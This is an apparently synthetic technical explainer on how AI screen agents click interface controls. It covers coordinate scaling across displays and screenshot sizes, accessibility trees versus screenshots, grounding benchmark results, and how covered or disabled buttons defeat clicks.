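# Reliability limits of screen-based automation: occlusion, display scaling, animation and missing accessibility labels

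## How software is operated through its screen

Screen-based automation means operating software through the interface built for people. A program reads the display, or the operating system's description of it, and sends the clicks and keystrokes that a person would otherwise make. The usual alternative is an API, a set of commands that one program offers to others. A lot of software has no API, or has one that covers only part of what the menus do, so the remaining functions can only be automated through the screen. This is less reliable because screens are designed for people, who notice when a window slides over a button. A program that sends clicks doesn't detect this unless a developer builds in a check.

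A screen agent is an AI system that operates software by repeatedly observing the interface and choosing which clicks, keystrokes and scrolls to send. The large AI laboratories all offer one to developers, and their documentation describes much the same cycle.

### One press of a button

Suppose a user asks an agent to close a document in a text editor, and the editor shows a dialog with three buttons: Don't Save, Cancel and Save. The agent should press Save, which involves two programs. The model, which usually runs on the AI laboratory's servers, chooses the action. The harness, which the developer runs on or beside the computer being controlled, captures the screen and carries out the action, because the model has no direct connection to the mouse.

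The harness first captures the display and sends the image, called the observation, to the model with the user's request. The model must then identify which part of the image the word "Save" refers to, a task known as grounding, and choose an action. A click is the obvious choice, though pressing the Enter key might also work. In the format described in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation for its Claude models, the model returns a click as an action name, `left_click`, and two coordinates. For example, 740 and 435 specify a point 740 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 435 pixels from the top.

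The harness then dispatches the click. It converts the coordinates into the display's units, if the two differ, and sends the operating system a mouse press and release at that point. The operating system finds the frontmost window there and passes the event to it, and the application determines which of its controls is under the pointer, a step called the hit test. The model's reason for clicking does not affect the result. If the control is the Save button, the editor runs the code behind it and writes the file.

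The harness then waits for the interface to settle. Anthropic's sample code waits half a second, while the sample in Google's *Computer Use* guide waits for the page to load and then for another second. The harness then captures the screen again and sends the new image to the model, so the model can check whether the dialog has gone. The cycle repeats until the model replies with ordinary text instead of another action.

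OpenAI warns in its current developer guide that the status "completed" on a requested action means only that the model has finished writing the request, and the harness still has to carry it out. Anthropic lets the harness acknowledge a click it has carried out with a bare "OK", which confirms that the click was sent. Neither message shows that the editor saved anything. To confirm a save, the agent has to look at the screen again or check the file.

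Agents sometimes take several actions without checking the screen between them. Claude can return a short batch, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, and the harness runs the actions in order. Typed text goes to the control with keyboard focus, which is normally the one the preceding click selected. Anthropic instructs developers to stop the batch when an action fails, but a click on the wrong control raises no error, so the batch continues and the text goes to the wrong place.

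### Screenshot, accessibility tree and DOM

A screenshot records what the display showed at one instant, including colours, shapes, rendered text and overlapping windows. It contains no list of controls, so the model has to infer from appearance that a grey rectangle is a button, and a picture of a dialog looks the same as a real one. Anything behind another window or further down a scrolling page is missing. Small text can also be lost if the harness shrinks the image to fit the model's limits, so Anthropic supplies a zoom action that returns one region at full resolution.

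The accessibility tree is a structured list of interface elements, with their names, roles, states and positions. Operating systems and browsers expose it to screen readers, the programs that read an interface aloud to blind users. The entry for a Save button might give its name as "Save", its role as "button", its state as enabled, and its position as the rectangle it occupies. The name is called the control's accessible name, or informally its label.

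MDN's *Accessibility tree*, an entry in Mozilla's reference site for web developers, explains how a browser builds the accessibility tree for a web page. The browser converts the page's markup into another tree, the Document Object Model (DOM), whose objects represent every element, attribute and piece of text. It then creates the accessibility tree from the DOM. In the example used in Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree*, the DOM contains a `<button>` element, which the browser draws and makes reachable by keyboard. Once the page attaches a click handler, a tap, a click or the Enter key will trigger it.

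The DOM and the accessibility tree do not match item for item. WICG's *accessibility tree*, a document from a community group that incubates proposals for web standards, notes that the attribute `aria-hidden` removes an element from the accessibility tree unless the element can take keyboard focus. The removed element stays in the DOM and may still be visible on the screen. The DOM also keeps elements that the page's styling hides from everyone. A page's scripts cannot correct the accessibility tree directly. According to New Zealand Government's *Browsers, code and assistive technologies*, a developer who wants to change a control's name or role there has to change the DOM or add ARIA attributes, the extra markup that declares such things to assistive software, so the information in the tree depends on how the page was written.

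The DOM also covers only the web page. A desktop editor built from native controls has no DOM, and the file-selection window that a browser opens belongs to the operating system. Some content inside the page is missing from both trees. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* documentation lists interfaces drawn on a canvas, embedded video, very long lists that are only partly rendered at any moment, frames embedded from another site, and remote-desktop windows, where the browser has only a video image of controls such as a Save button.

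An accessibility tree can also be very large, so Anthropic tells developers to truncate the output at 50,000 characters and let Claude request a smaller part. When the tree is filtered to interactive elements, reading it for a typical page often uses fewer tokens than sending a screenshot.

### Naming a place and naming a control

The click at (740, 435) is a coordinate action, meaning a click sent to a point on the screen regardless of what is there when it arrives. The point was chosen because the Save button appeared to be there, but the coordinates don't identify the button. If the dialog has moved 60 pixels to the right since the screenshot, the click still goes to (740, 435), where the Cancel button may now be. Coordinates alone also leave little for a safety check to test. The example check in Anthropic's documentation can only confirm that they fall within the display.

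Google's current models nearly supply the missing record by sending a short statement of intent with each action, for example that a click is meant for the destination search box. A harness could in principle compare this statement with what is under the pointer, but the sample harness only logs it and clicks the coordinates without checking.

An element action targets an identified interface element instead of a point on the screen. The harness reads the accessibility tree and gives each element a tag, so the model receives a line such as `button "Save" [ref_7]` and returns `ref_7`. Playwright, a browser-testing tool that many agents now use, works this way. The harness keeps a table that links each tag to its element, so it can act on the element even if it has moved. For this reason, Anthropic recommends using tags instead of coordinates on pages with a usable accessibility tree.

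References also go out of date, but when the page navigates or its DOM changes materially, the harness can detect that `ref_7` no longer matches any element and return an error, and the model reads the page again. The developer must track references carefully for this to work, because Anthropic's servers cannot detect a stale one. Anthropic's documentation warns against renumbering elements while the model still holds the old tags, since `ref_7` might then refer to the Cancel button without causing an error. How the harness clicks also matters. Some tools look up the element's current position and send an ordinary mouse click there, so the hit test still determines which element receives the click. Others invoke the control's own press command and bypass the pointer.

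### Four questions about the Save button

Whether the agent's click saves the document depends on four questions, and answering one well does not help answer the others.

To click a button, the harness needs its position in the display's coordinate frame, which is the origin and unit used to express positions. The model takes its coordinates from an image that may have fewer pixels than the display. Display scaling failures occur when the harness doesn't convert these coordinates to the display's frame. The click then lands in the wrong place, and will do so again on the next attempt.

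A button is occluded when something covers it, such as another window or a notification that has slid over the corner of the dialog. The button's position is still correct and the accessibility tree may still list it, but a hit test at that position returns the covering element, so a click would not reach the button.

Many applications label the Save button with a small picture of a floppy disk instead of the word "Save". If the developer gave that icon no accessible name, the accessibility tree lists a button without a name. An agent working from the screenshot can try to recognise the picture, but it may pick a similar-looking icon instead.

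The screen can change between the moment the harness captures it and the moment the agent's click arrives, an interval called the observation-to-action gap. A dialog may still be sliding into position when the harness captures it, or the application may replace it with an error message before the click arrives. The agent then acts on a stale observation, one that was correct when captured but no longer is.

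Developers tend to guard against some of these problems but not others. Anthropic's troubleshooting table for missed clicks covers unscaled coordinates, targets too small to make out, and visually similar neighbours, which are all problems of locating or identifying the target. The table has no row for a covered button or for a screen that changed after the screenshot. A sample harness from OpenAI measures the target's rectangle again just before clicking and cancels the click if the chosen point now falls outside it. This guards against movement, but it would not catch a pop-up covering the target, because the rectangle underneath does not move.

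### From test scripts to current agents

Programmers knew these problems long before language models could read a screen. Software teams write interface tests, which are scripts that click through an application after each change and check what happens. Office automation, often called "robotic process automation", uses similar scripts for clerical work such as copying invoice figures from one program to another. Both kinds of script break when a button moves or a page loads slowly. An earlier edition of OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* recommended the testing tools Playwright and Selenium as the fastest way to get a working browser agent. Agents can now do the testing too, and Anthropic suggests that developers have Claude Code, its programming agent, test a new application by clicking through it and taking a screenshot at each step, without a test script.

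Anthropic's current desktop toolset gives Claude 17 actions and relies only on screenshots and coordinates. Its browser toolset adds the accessibility tree, and Claude switches between references to elements in the tree and coordinates depending on what the page exposes. Google's tool covers browsers, Android phones and desktops. It receives screenshots and returns clicks on a grid numbered 0 to 999 in each direction, which the harness scales to the real screen.

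OpenAI offers three ways for a model to operate an interface. One tool returns mouse and keyboard actions with coordinates, and another lets the model pick browser elements by reference. For GPT-6 Astra, the company recommends the third, in which the model writes short programs that operate the interface. These programs can use either elements or coordinates. A program written for Playwright can address a button as an element, while OpenAI's desktop example uses PyAutoGUI, a Python library for mouse and keyboard control, and tells the model to work in screenshot coordinates.

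OpenAI's Codex app for the Mac seems to rely most on interface elements. In April 2026 MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* reported that Codex primarily reads each application's accessibility tree and uses screenshots and coordinate clicks as a fallback. This is a journalist's account and not a specification, though the reviewer had tested the product's predecessor and could watch the model reason about the tree. OpenAI's *Computer Use* page for Codex says only that the app needs the Mac's Screen Recording permission to see a program and its Accessibility permission to click, type and navigate. OpenAI had taken a similar approach before. Its *Publishers and Developers FAQ* told website owners that the agent in its Atlas browser, since retired, interpreted pages through the same labels and roles that support screen readers.

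The MacStories reviewer, who had years of experience with scripts of this kind, also reported that such a tree returns a great deal of text about every element in a window, and that the wanted control can be 20 levels down. When the tree doesn't provide what Codex needs, Codex uses its fallback, so a single task may involve both kinds of action and be subject to the weaknesses of each.

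## Display scaling and clicks in the wrong place

A click can miss the Save button because of the harness or because of the model. In a conversion error, the model finds the button in the screenshot, but the harness sends the click's coordinates in the wrong unit or measures them from the wrong corner. In a recognition error, the harness converts the position correctly, but the model chose the wrong place, perhaps because the button was only a few pixels wide in the image or the page looked unlike those in the model's training data. The two errors look much the same in a log of coordinates, but correcting the arithmetic fixes only conversion errors.

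### Three units for one position

Screen positions on a laptop are measured in at least two units. Physical pixels are the dots that make up the panel, and logical points are the units the operating system uses to place windows and the mouse pointer. On a dense panel, one point spans several physical pixels, which keeps text and buttons at a readable size. The device pixel ratio is the number of physical pixels per point along one dimension. A panel 3024 pixels wide that the operating system treats as 1512 points wide has a ratio of 2, the usual value for Apple's Retina displays.

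A screen agent adds a third unit, the pixels of the shrunken screenshot in which the model answers. These resized image pixels usually match neither the panel's pixels nor the points. To click, the harness applies the same conversion to each axis:

screen = scale × image + offset

Here "image" is the coordinate from the model, and the scale is the number of screen units per image pixel. The offset is the screen position of the image's left edge (for the horizontal axis) or top edge (for the vertical axis). It is zero when the screenshot shows a single whole display, and usually nonzero when the screenshot shows one window.

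Suppose the laptop's display has 3024 × 1964 physical pixels and 1512 × 982 points. The harness shrinks the screenshot to 1280 × 831, and the model locates the Save button and returns (640, 415). The function that moves the mouse takes coordinates in points. The horizontal scale is 1512 ÷ 1280, or 1.181, and the vertical scale is 982 ÷ 831, or 1.182. The correct click is at about (756, 490), very near the middle of the display.

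If the harness doesn't scale the answer, the click goes to (640, 415), which is 116 points too far left and 75 too high. In a dialog with three buttons in a row, the click could easily land on blank space or a different button.

The harness might instead convert the answer to physical pixels, using 3024 ÷ 1280 and 1964 ÷ 831. That gives about (1512, 981), which is the correct position in physical pixels. But the mouse function takes points, so the click is aimed at the bottom right corner, one point beyond the last column of the display. A check that coordinates fall within the display, like the one in Anthropic's sample code, would stop this click, but it would not catch the same mistake for a target in the upper left quarter of the screen. For example, a target at (320, 200) in the image belongs at (378, 236) in points, and the faulty conversion sends the click to (756, 473), well inside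 the display.

Developers can pick up this mistake by copying published code. The usage example in Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) takes the screen's dimensions from the screenshot file and scales the model's coordinates back up to them. The same post warns that screenshots on a Mac often have twice the resolution of the screen's coordinates. On such a Mac, the example would produce physical pixels, and a mouse function that expects points would click twice as far from the top left corner as intended. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* corrects this by also dividing by the display's scale factor, which turns 1512 back into 756. A harness can instead ask the operating system for the display's size in the unit the mouse function uses.

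### Scale errors and offset errors

If the harness uses the wrong scale, a click misses by the difference between the wrong scale and the right one, multiplied by the image coordinate. The miss is zero at the origin and grows in proportion to the distance from it. On the laptop above, an unscaled click misses by about 0.18 points for every image pixel, which is 12 points for a target 64 pixels from the left edge, 116 points in the middle, and 220 points for a target 64 pixels from the right edge. A large menu button in the top left corner would still respond, so a developer who tests only there may conclude that the clicks are accurate.

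A wrong offset shifts every click by the same amount. Suppose the harness captures a single window whose top left corner is at (200, 120) on the screen, then treats the returned window coordinates as screen coordinates. Every click lands 200 points too far left and 120 points too high.

Clicking two known targets that are far apart can distinguish an offset error from a scale error. If both clicks miss by the same amount, the offset is wrong, and if the misses grow across the screen, the scale is wrong. The same two targets are enough to calculate the correct values. The scale is the distance between the targets on the screen divided by the distance between them in the image, and the offset is either target's screen position minus its scaled image position.

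Anthropic's troubleshooting table lists unscaled coordinates as the likely cause of clicks that are "consistently offset in one direction". A scale error fits this description because it moves every click towards the top left corner or every click away from it. But a wrong window origin also produces misses in one direction, so the developer also has to compare how far each click misses.

A scaling mismatch raises no error. Orgo, a company that supplies virtual computers for agents, gives the example of a harness that assumes a 1024 × 768 screen when the computer is running at 1280 × 720. A click meant for a button at x = 1200 lands near x = 960, which is 20% short. Vertically, the click overshoots because 768 is larger than 720, so a click meant for y = 600 lands at y = 640. To an observer, the agent seems to be confidently choosing the wrong control. Comparing a fresh screenshot with the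 old one would not reveal the fault either, because nothing on the screen has moved.

### Monitors, Windows scaling and browser zoom

With two displays, the right scale and offset depend on which one the target is on. Suppose the laptop has an external monitor to its right, with the top edges aligned. The monitor has 1920 × 1080 physical pixels and a device pixel ratio of 1. In points, it begins at x = 1512, where the laptop's screen ends. If the harness captures this monitor and shrinks the image to 1280 × 720, the scale is 1.5 and the horizontal offset is 1512, so a click on the middle of the image should go to (2472, 540). If the harness leaves out the offset, the click goes to (960, 540), which is on the laptop. If it adds the offset but uses the laptop's scale, the click lands 204 points too far left and 115 points too high.

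No single scale can convert pixels to points in a screenshot that joins both screens in physical pixels. The laptop fills the first 3024 columns at two pixels per point, and the monitor fills the next 1920 at one pixel per point. A harness that uses the total width in points divided by the total width in pixels as its scale misplaces the centre of each screen by 294 points. The harness has to work out which screen the target is on before converting its coordinates. If a monitor is placed to the left of the main one, its horizontal coordinates are negative, and a bounds check that accepts only positive numbers will reject correct clicks.

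Many older Windows programs do not account for display scaling and always treat one unit of layout as one physical pixel. When the user sets the display to 150%, Windows reports a 1920 × 1080 screen to such a program as 1280 × 720, lets it draw at that size, and stretches the result. If this is the program being automated, a correct physical click still works, because Windows converts the pointer's position before passing it on. However, the stretched text is blurred, which makes it harder for the model to read.

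The problem is worse when the harness itself is unaware of display scaling. Windows then typically interprets its mouse positions in the smaller coordinate space it presents to unaware programs. If the screenshot came from another tool in physical pixels, a click intended for (960, 540) lands at (1440, 810). A harness on Windows should therefore declare itself aware of each monitor's scaling, so that it receives physical pixels on all of them.

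Browser zoom doesn't affect the conversion when the harness captures the whole screen and clicks through the operating system, because the screenshot and the mouse both use screen units. It does matter when the harness takes a button's position from the page. The DOM gives positions in CSS pixels, counted from the top left corner of the visible page, and at 70% zoom each CSS pixel covers 0.7 of a point. Suppose the visible page begins at (100, 140) on the screen, below the toolbars, and the DOM puts the Save button at (500, 300). The correct click is at (450, 350). Leaving out the zoom gives (600, 440), and leaving out the page's origin gives (350, 210).

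The device pixel ratio that the browser reports to scripts also includes the zoom. On a Retina display at 70% zoom, the ratio is 1.4, not 2. A harness that reads the ratio once at the start, or treats it as a property of the display, will use the wrong value as soon as the zoom changes.

On a Mac, the accessibility tree gives each element's rectangle in points, while a full-size screenshot is in physical pixels. Some harnesses combine the two by drawing a numbered box on the screenshot around each control in the tree. The tree places the Save button at (756, 490), but the button appears at about (1512, 981) in the full-size screenshot. If the harness doesn't convert the position, the box surrounds something else, and the model will choose a number that belongs to the wrong control. Some Mac programming interfaces also count upwards from the bottom of the screen, so flipping their vertical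 coordinates requires a scale of −1 and an offset equal to the screen's height. On Windows, the accessibility interface reports physical pixels, which a harness that isn't DPI-aware is liable to misread.

The correct scale can also change during a task, as in AgentHijack's resolution-change test, so a careful harness remeasures the screen with each screenshot and stores the scale with the image.

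### Screenshot sizes in current laboratory guidance

Every laboratory limits the size of the images its models process, and the limits differ between models from the same company. The models divide an image into small square patches, so the limit is usually a maximum number of patches and a maximum length for each side. The Claude limits come from Anthropic's *Vision* guide and the GPT limits from OpenAI's guide to image input. The two companies use slightly different patch sizes.

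| Models | Limit for a screenshot | Suggested size |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 pixels on the long side; 4,784 patches of 28 × 28 | 1920 × 1080 as a start on Opus 4.7 |
| Other Claude models | 1,568 pixels on the long side; 1,568 patches of 28 × 28 | 1280 × 720 for the 4.6 family |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 | 65,535 pixels on a side; 30,000 patches of 32 × 32 | The original size |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | 6,000 pixels on a side; 10,000 patches of 32 × 32 | The original size; 1440 × 900 or 1600 × 900 if shrunk |
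| Gemini 3.x, Gemini 2.5 | The model answers on a grid, whatever the size | 1440 × 900 in the sample code |

The OpenAI limits in the table apply when the developer sets the image's detail level to "original", as the company advises for computer use. If the developer sets nothing, GPT-5.5 and later models use "original", but GPT-5.4 uses "high", which shrinks a 3024 × 1964 screenshot to less than 2,000 pixels across. In its current guide to computer use, OpenAI tells developers who shrink a screenshot to map the model's coordinates back before acting. The two smaller sizes in the table come from an earlier edition of the guide, in which OpenAI reported "strong performance" with them but gave no figures.

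Claude's image size limits are easy to misapply. On the older models, a 1920 × 1080 screenshot becomes 1456 × 819 because the patch limit takes effect before the limit on the long side. A developer who considers only the long side would expect 1568 × 882, and the resulting scale error would put clicks at the right edge of the screen 137 pixels too far left. Claude also pads each image at the bottom and right until both sides are multiples of 28, so 819 rows become 840. The padding doesn't move the origin, but dividing by 840 instead of 819 puts clicks near the bottom of the screen up to 27 pixels too high.

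With earlier versions of Anthropic's computer use tool, the service shrank oversized screenshots without telling the harness. In its May post, Anthropic called the resulting mismatch the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions and put correct resizing ahead of almost any other improvement. The current tool rejects oversized screenshots with an error, which improves reliability because the developer learns about the problem before the first click. Anthropic still resizes images sent outside the tool unless the developer asks for an error instead. Neither approach can check what the harness does with the click coordinates the model returns.

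Anthropic's advice on screenshot size is partly out of date for its newer models. The tool's documentation recommends 1024 × 768 or 1280 × 720 for desktop tasks and warns against going above 1920 × 1080. Its sample code applies the older limits of 1,568 pixels and 1.15 megapixels, which reduce a 1512 × 982 screenshot to 1330 × 864. All the models that accept the newest version of the tool have the higher limits and could take that screenshot at full size. The sample code still clicks accurately because it keeps the scale it used, but it discards detail unnecessarily. The May post reports a meaningful improvement from 720p to 1080p on Opus 4.7, so 1080p seems the better starting point for newer models. This result comes from Anthropic's internal tests, and the company expects its findings to change with new models.

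Larger images also reverse the direction of the error when coordinates aren't converted. Under Anthropic's published resizing rule, a newer Claude model can receive the full laptop screenshot at 2380 × 1546. The image then has more pixels than the screen has points, and the scale factor falls to 0.635. The Save button appears at (1190, 773) in the image, so an unscaled click lands too far down and to the right, instead of too far up and to the left as it did with the 1280-pixel image. A developer who corrected the earlier error with a fixed factor of 1.18 would now make the error bigger.

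Google's grid works regardless of image size: the Save button stays at about (500, 499) however much the harness shrinks the screenshot. The harness still needs the screen size in the unit the mouse uses, which Orgo's example gets wrong. The grid is also coarse on large screens. One step covers 1.4 pixels on the 1440-pixel browser window in Google's sample and 3.8 pixels on a 4K display. That hardly matters for a button, but it leaves few usable positions on a small checkbox. Browserless, which hosts browsers for automation, lists Gemini 3.8 Flash as Google's recommended model for this work and says Gemini 4 Argon also supports the tool.

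Shrinking can also distort the picture. Resizing the laptop's 1512 × 982 screen to a 1280 × 720 image squashes it vertically. The harness can place clicks correctly if it uses a separate scale for each axis, 1.18 across and 1.36 down. If it uses 1.18 for both, a click near the bottom of the screen lands about 130 points too high. Even with the right scales, the model has to recognise flattened icons, which is why Anthropic recommends keeping the original proportions.

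### Recognising a button at another size

Conversion can't restore detail that the image has lost. Anthropic's May post gives the example of a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K display, which shrinks to about 5 pixels when the harness reduces the screenshot to 1280 × 720. A click three image pixels from the middle of the box then misses it, and the model may have trouble seeing whether the box is ticked. According to Anthropic, large and medium-sized controls such as buttons and menu items remain reliable at all the sizes it recommends, but checkboxes, small toggles, dropdown arrows and system tray icons are more difficult.

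Size can affect recognition even when the target is fully visible. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested this on saved web pages in *GUI-Perturbed*. They took 390 steps from recorded browsing sessions, each with one correct target, and rendered every page in four versions: unchanged, with different styling and shuffled elements, with smaller text, and zoomed out to 70%. They remeasured the target's rectangle in each version and counted an answer as correct if the model's point fell inside it, so a wrong coordinate frame can't explain the misses.

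The three models have 7 billion parameters each and share the same base, Qwen2.5-VL. UI-TARS-1.5 adds training on interface data, and GTA1 builds on UI-TARS-1.5 with reinforcement learning that rewards correct clicks. Each model received direct instructions, which named the target ("the Submit button"), and relational instructions, which described its position ("the button above the email field").

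| Model | Direct instruction, at 100% and 70% zoom | Relational instruction, at 100% and 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|
| GTA1 | 92.8%, 89.2% | 65.8%, 57.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 91.0%, 84.9% | 35.0%, 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.9%, 83.6% | 45.0%, 40.1% |

Zooming out lowered the models' accuracy by 3.3 to 7.9 percentage points. The researchers tested each combination of model and instruction with and without step-by-step reasoning, and 9 of the 12 losses were statistically significant. Changing the instruction lowered accuracy far more, by 27 to 56 points on the unchanged pages, which suggests that a model that finds a button by its name may be quite poor at finding it by the elements around it.

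Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised where things tend to be at one fixed scale, citing clicks at the spot where the target had been before the zoom. Memorisation may well be part of the cause, but the test also made the targets smaller. At 70% zoom a button has about half its former area, so a model that aimed just as well as before would still miss more often. The version with smaller text caused no significant loss, which suggests that harder reading is not the main cause, but this result doesn't separate the effect of memorised positions from that of smaller targets.

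### Why the average hides changed outcomes

The losses in the table understate how much the models' behaviour changed. Across all three models and both kinds of instruction, Wang and colleagues compared 4,680 pairs of answers, one on the original page and one on the zoomed page. In 485 pairs a hit became a miss, and in 241 a miss became a hit. The change in average accuracy reflects only the difference, 244 pairs (5.2%), but the outcome changed in 726 pairs (15.5%).

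This is clearer on the restyled pages, where 378 outcomes got worse and 320 got better. Nearly as many outcomes flipped as under the zoom (698, or 14.9%), but accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change. These flips matter to a company that uses an agent to press the same 20 buttons every day, even though they barely affect overall accuracy. If a redesign breaks three of those buttons, the company has a problem even if the agent can now press three others it used to miss.

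Some of the flips may not be caused by changes to the page. A model can give different answers to the same screenshot on different runs, and the experiment's 16 conditions do not include a second run on the unchanged page. The flip rates are therefore best read as an upper limit on what the zoom or the styling caused. Under the zoom, however, losses outnumbered gains by about two to one, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

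The study's other limit is that its seven-billion-parameter models are small compared with those that the large laboratories sell for computer use. Those companies don't publish results on this test. The study shows that a modest change of zoom can affect a model that scores about 90% on ordinary pages, but it doesn't measure the effect for Claude, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini.

Extra training did not fix the problem when the researchers tried it. They trained UI-TARS-1.5 further on altered pages, adjusting only a small set of added weights equal to 0.042% of the model's parameters. Accuracy fell slightly with 6,500 examples and further with 25,000. On zoomed pages with direct instructions, the larger set lowered it from 85.3% to 77.2%. This is weak evidence about full-scale training, which can change much more of the model, but it suggests that adding zoomed screenshots is unlikely to be a quick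 fix.

### Tiny targets and zooming in

The hardest published test of small targets is ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses high-resolution screenshots of professional desktop software with many small icons crowded around the work area. Wang and colleagues reproduce the published scores of their three models on this test and on ScreenSpot-v2, a more general set of desktop, web and mobile screens. Qwen2.5-VL falls from 88.8% on ScreenSpot-v2 to 27.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, UI-TARS-1.5 from 89.7% to 42.0%, and GTA1 from 92.4% to 50.1%. The best ScreenSpot-Pro result they cite for any model is 80.5%, or about one wrong answer in five.

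Professional software has unfamiliar icons and specialised vocabulary as well as small targets, so target size can't explain the whole drop between the two tests. The ScreenSpot-Pro figure is still the more relevant one for somebody deciding whether to automate a video editor or a drawing program. Even 80.5% is low for a task with many clicks. If each click succeeded independently at that rate and the agent never corrected a mistake, it would get all ten clicks right in a ten-click sequence about 11% of the time.

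The usual aid is to let the model look more closely before it clicks. Anthropic's zoom action shows the checkbox that had shrunk to 5 pixels at a width of 16 pixels or more. The model still gives its click in the coordinates of the full screenshot, so the conversion to the screen stays the same. Zooming therefore helps the model identify the target but doesn't let it specify the click more precisely, because one pixel of the 1280-pixel screenshot still covers three physical pixels on the 4K display.

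A developer who builds a separate zoom step can have the model answer in the coordinates of the enlarged crop. This allows finer aim but adds another conversion. Suppose the crop covers the part of the screenshot from (800, 400) to (1120, 580) and the harness enlarges it to 1280 × 720. To convert a point in the crop to screenshot coordinates, the harness divides both coordinates by 4, then adds 800 to the first and 400 to the second. The middle of the crop, (640, 360), becomes (960, 490) in the screenshot, which the harness must then convert to screen coordinates. If it skips the conversion from crop to screenshot, the click has both a scale error and an offset error.

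Anthropic recommends zooming for crowded interfaces but gives no figure for how much it helps. It reports that cutting the screenshot into tiles and sending them separately brought no consistent improvement in its internal tests, and neither did drawing a grid of coordinates over the image. The company doesn't explain why zooming works better than these related techniques. One plausible reason is that a zooming model has already seen the whole screen and chooses where to look, whereas a fixed tile can separate a control from the label that identifies it.

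Developers can also enlarge the target before taking the screenshot. Anthropic suggests zooming in the browser, lowering the display's pixel density or raising the interface scaling, and says even a modest increase helps disproportionately. Wang and colleagues tested only zooming out, so their results don't show how much zooming in would improve accuracy. Each of these changes also alters the device pixel ratio or the screen's size in points, so a harness with a fixed scale will miss the enlarged button. For the smallest controls, Anthropic suggests keyboard shortcuts or the Tab key, which need no coordinates.

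## Covered windows and hidden targets

A harness can convert a position correctly and still click the wrong program if another window covers the button. A screen position has only two coordinates, so it doesn't specify which of several overlapping windows, or overlapping elements inside a window, is the target.

### Stacking order and the hit test

Stacking order is the front-to-back order of everything on the screen. The operating system normally moves a window to the front when the user clicks it, although notifications and floating video calls may stay above it. Elements inside a window have a stacking order too, so a cookie notice can cover a button on the same web page.

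Researchers measure occlusion with the visible ratio, which is the target's exposed area divided by its total area. Suppose a Save button is 120 pixels wide and 40 high, and a chat window covers the right-hand 72 pixels. The exposed strip is 48 pixels wide, so the visible ratio is 40%.

The hit test checks windows from front to back, then the elements of one window in the same order, and skips anything that does not accept clicks. Whether something is visible is separate from whether it accepts clicks. Microsoft's *Like the cake, WS_EX_TRANSPARENT is a lie* (2012) distinguishes two unrelated meanings of "transparent" on Windows, one where the pixels underneath may show through and one where clicks may pass through. On web pages, the hit test likewise skips an element styled with `pointer-events: none`, even if it is visible, so a click there goes to whatever is beneath (Xidorn, *Clarifying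 elementsFromPoint and pointer-events*, 2015).

Different Windows functions use different methods to decide whether a click passes through a window. For the web, van Kesteren (2024), who edits web standards, remarked that somebody still needed to define hit testing. A harness that looks up what lies at a point will usually find the same target a click there would reach, but unusual windows and layers can produce exceptions.

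### Other reasons a target is missing or unresponsive

An agent may fail to find or press a button even when nothing covers it. The remedy depends on the cause, which a screenshot alone often doesn't show.

| State of the target | What the screenshot shows | What the accessibility tree may list | What a click at the target's position reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by another window | The covering window and any exposed part of the target | The target, with a valid position and no sign of the cover | The covering window, except on the exposed part |
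| Scrolled out of view | No part of the target | The target, marked as off-screen | Whatever else is at that point, if anything |
| In a minimised window | At most an icon in the taskbar or dock | The target, marked as off-screen, or no entry | Nothing useful, since the window is not on the display |
| Disabled | The target, usually greyed out | The target, marked as not enabled | The disabled control or its container, usually with no effect |
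| Under a layer that passes clicks through | The target, perhaps tinted | The target and perhaps the layer | The target |
| Under an invisible layer that takes clicks | The target, looking normal | The target and perhaps the layer | The layer |

Scrolling can bring back a target that has scrolled out of view, and restoring a minimised window brings back its contents. Minimised windows can have misleading positions. Raymond Chen (2004), a long-time Windows developer, explained that Windows NT, the ancestor of current versions, places them at coordinates of −32000. A harness that calculates a click from such a position will aim far outside the display. Windows may raise an error in this case, since Microsoft's *Troubleshooting Exceptions* lists a minimised window and an off-screen element as possible reasons why a request for a clickable point fails.

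A disabled button needs a different remedy, because it won't work until the user does something else, such as filling in a required field. The accessibility tree records this state directly, but an agent working from pixels has to infer it from the button's grey colour. *MMBench-GUI* (2025), a set of tests for interface agents, lists distinguishing greyed-out areas from active ones as one of the main difficulties of grounding.

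The accessibility tree is much less helpful about occlusion. Windows gives each element an `IsOffscreen` property, which Microsoft's *Automation Element Property Identifiers* defines as true when the element is entirely scrolled or collapsed out of view, or is in a minimised window. Under this definition, covering windows do not affect the value, so a Save button completely hidden behind a browser can have a valid rectangle and an `IsOffscreen` value of false. A developer could easily mistake the property for a visibility check. *IsOffscreen Method*, from the documentation for Avalonia, a toolkit for building desktop programs, describes the same result for a covered element and lists no macOS equivalent of the property.

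This happens because each application describes its own controls in the tree, and the text editor normally has no information about which other programs' windows cover its controls. Its description is accurate but doesn't cover the whole desktop. To find out whether a click would reach the button, the harness needs a hit test that includes every window.

### A button with its centre covered

Suppose the Save button from the earlier example occupies the rectangle from (700, 400) to (820, 440) on a Windows display, and the chat window covers everything to the right of x = 748. The button's centre is at (760, 420), under the chat window. A harness that takes the rectangle from the accessibility tree and clicks its centre will click the chat window. That may open a conversation. It also gives the chat window keyboard focus, so a file name the agent types next could end up in a message.

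The left edge of the button is still clickable, and a routine in *ClickablePoint.cs*, a source file from Microsoft's .NET accessibility library, would find it. The routine first runs a hit test at the button's centre and accepts that point only if the element there is the button. Here the element is part of the chat window, so the routine checks whether that window covers the whole button, in which case it would stop looking. The window covers only part of the button, so the routine tries points one pixel inside the middle of each side. The top and bottom points, (760, 401) and (760, 439), are also covered, but the left one, (701, 420), belongs to the Save button, and the routine returns it.

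If all four sides had failed, the routine would have tried a coarse grid and then a diagonal line of points. For a button of this size, the whole search covers 34 points and can miss a small opening. It would miss an 8-pixel square in the bottom left corner, for example. According to a comment in the code, this is acceptable because a longer search may not be worth the time.

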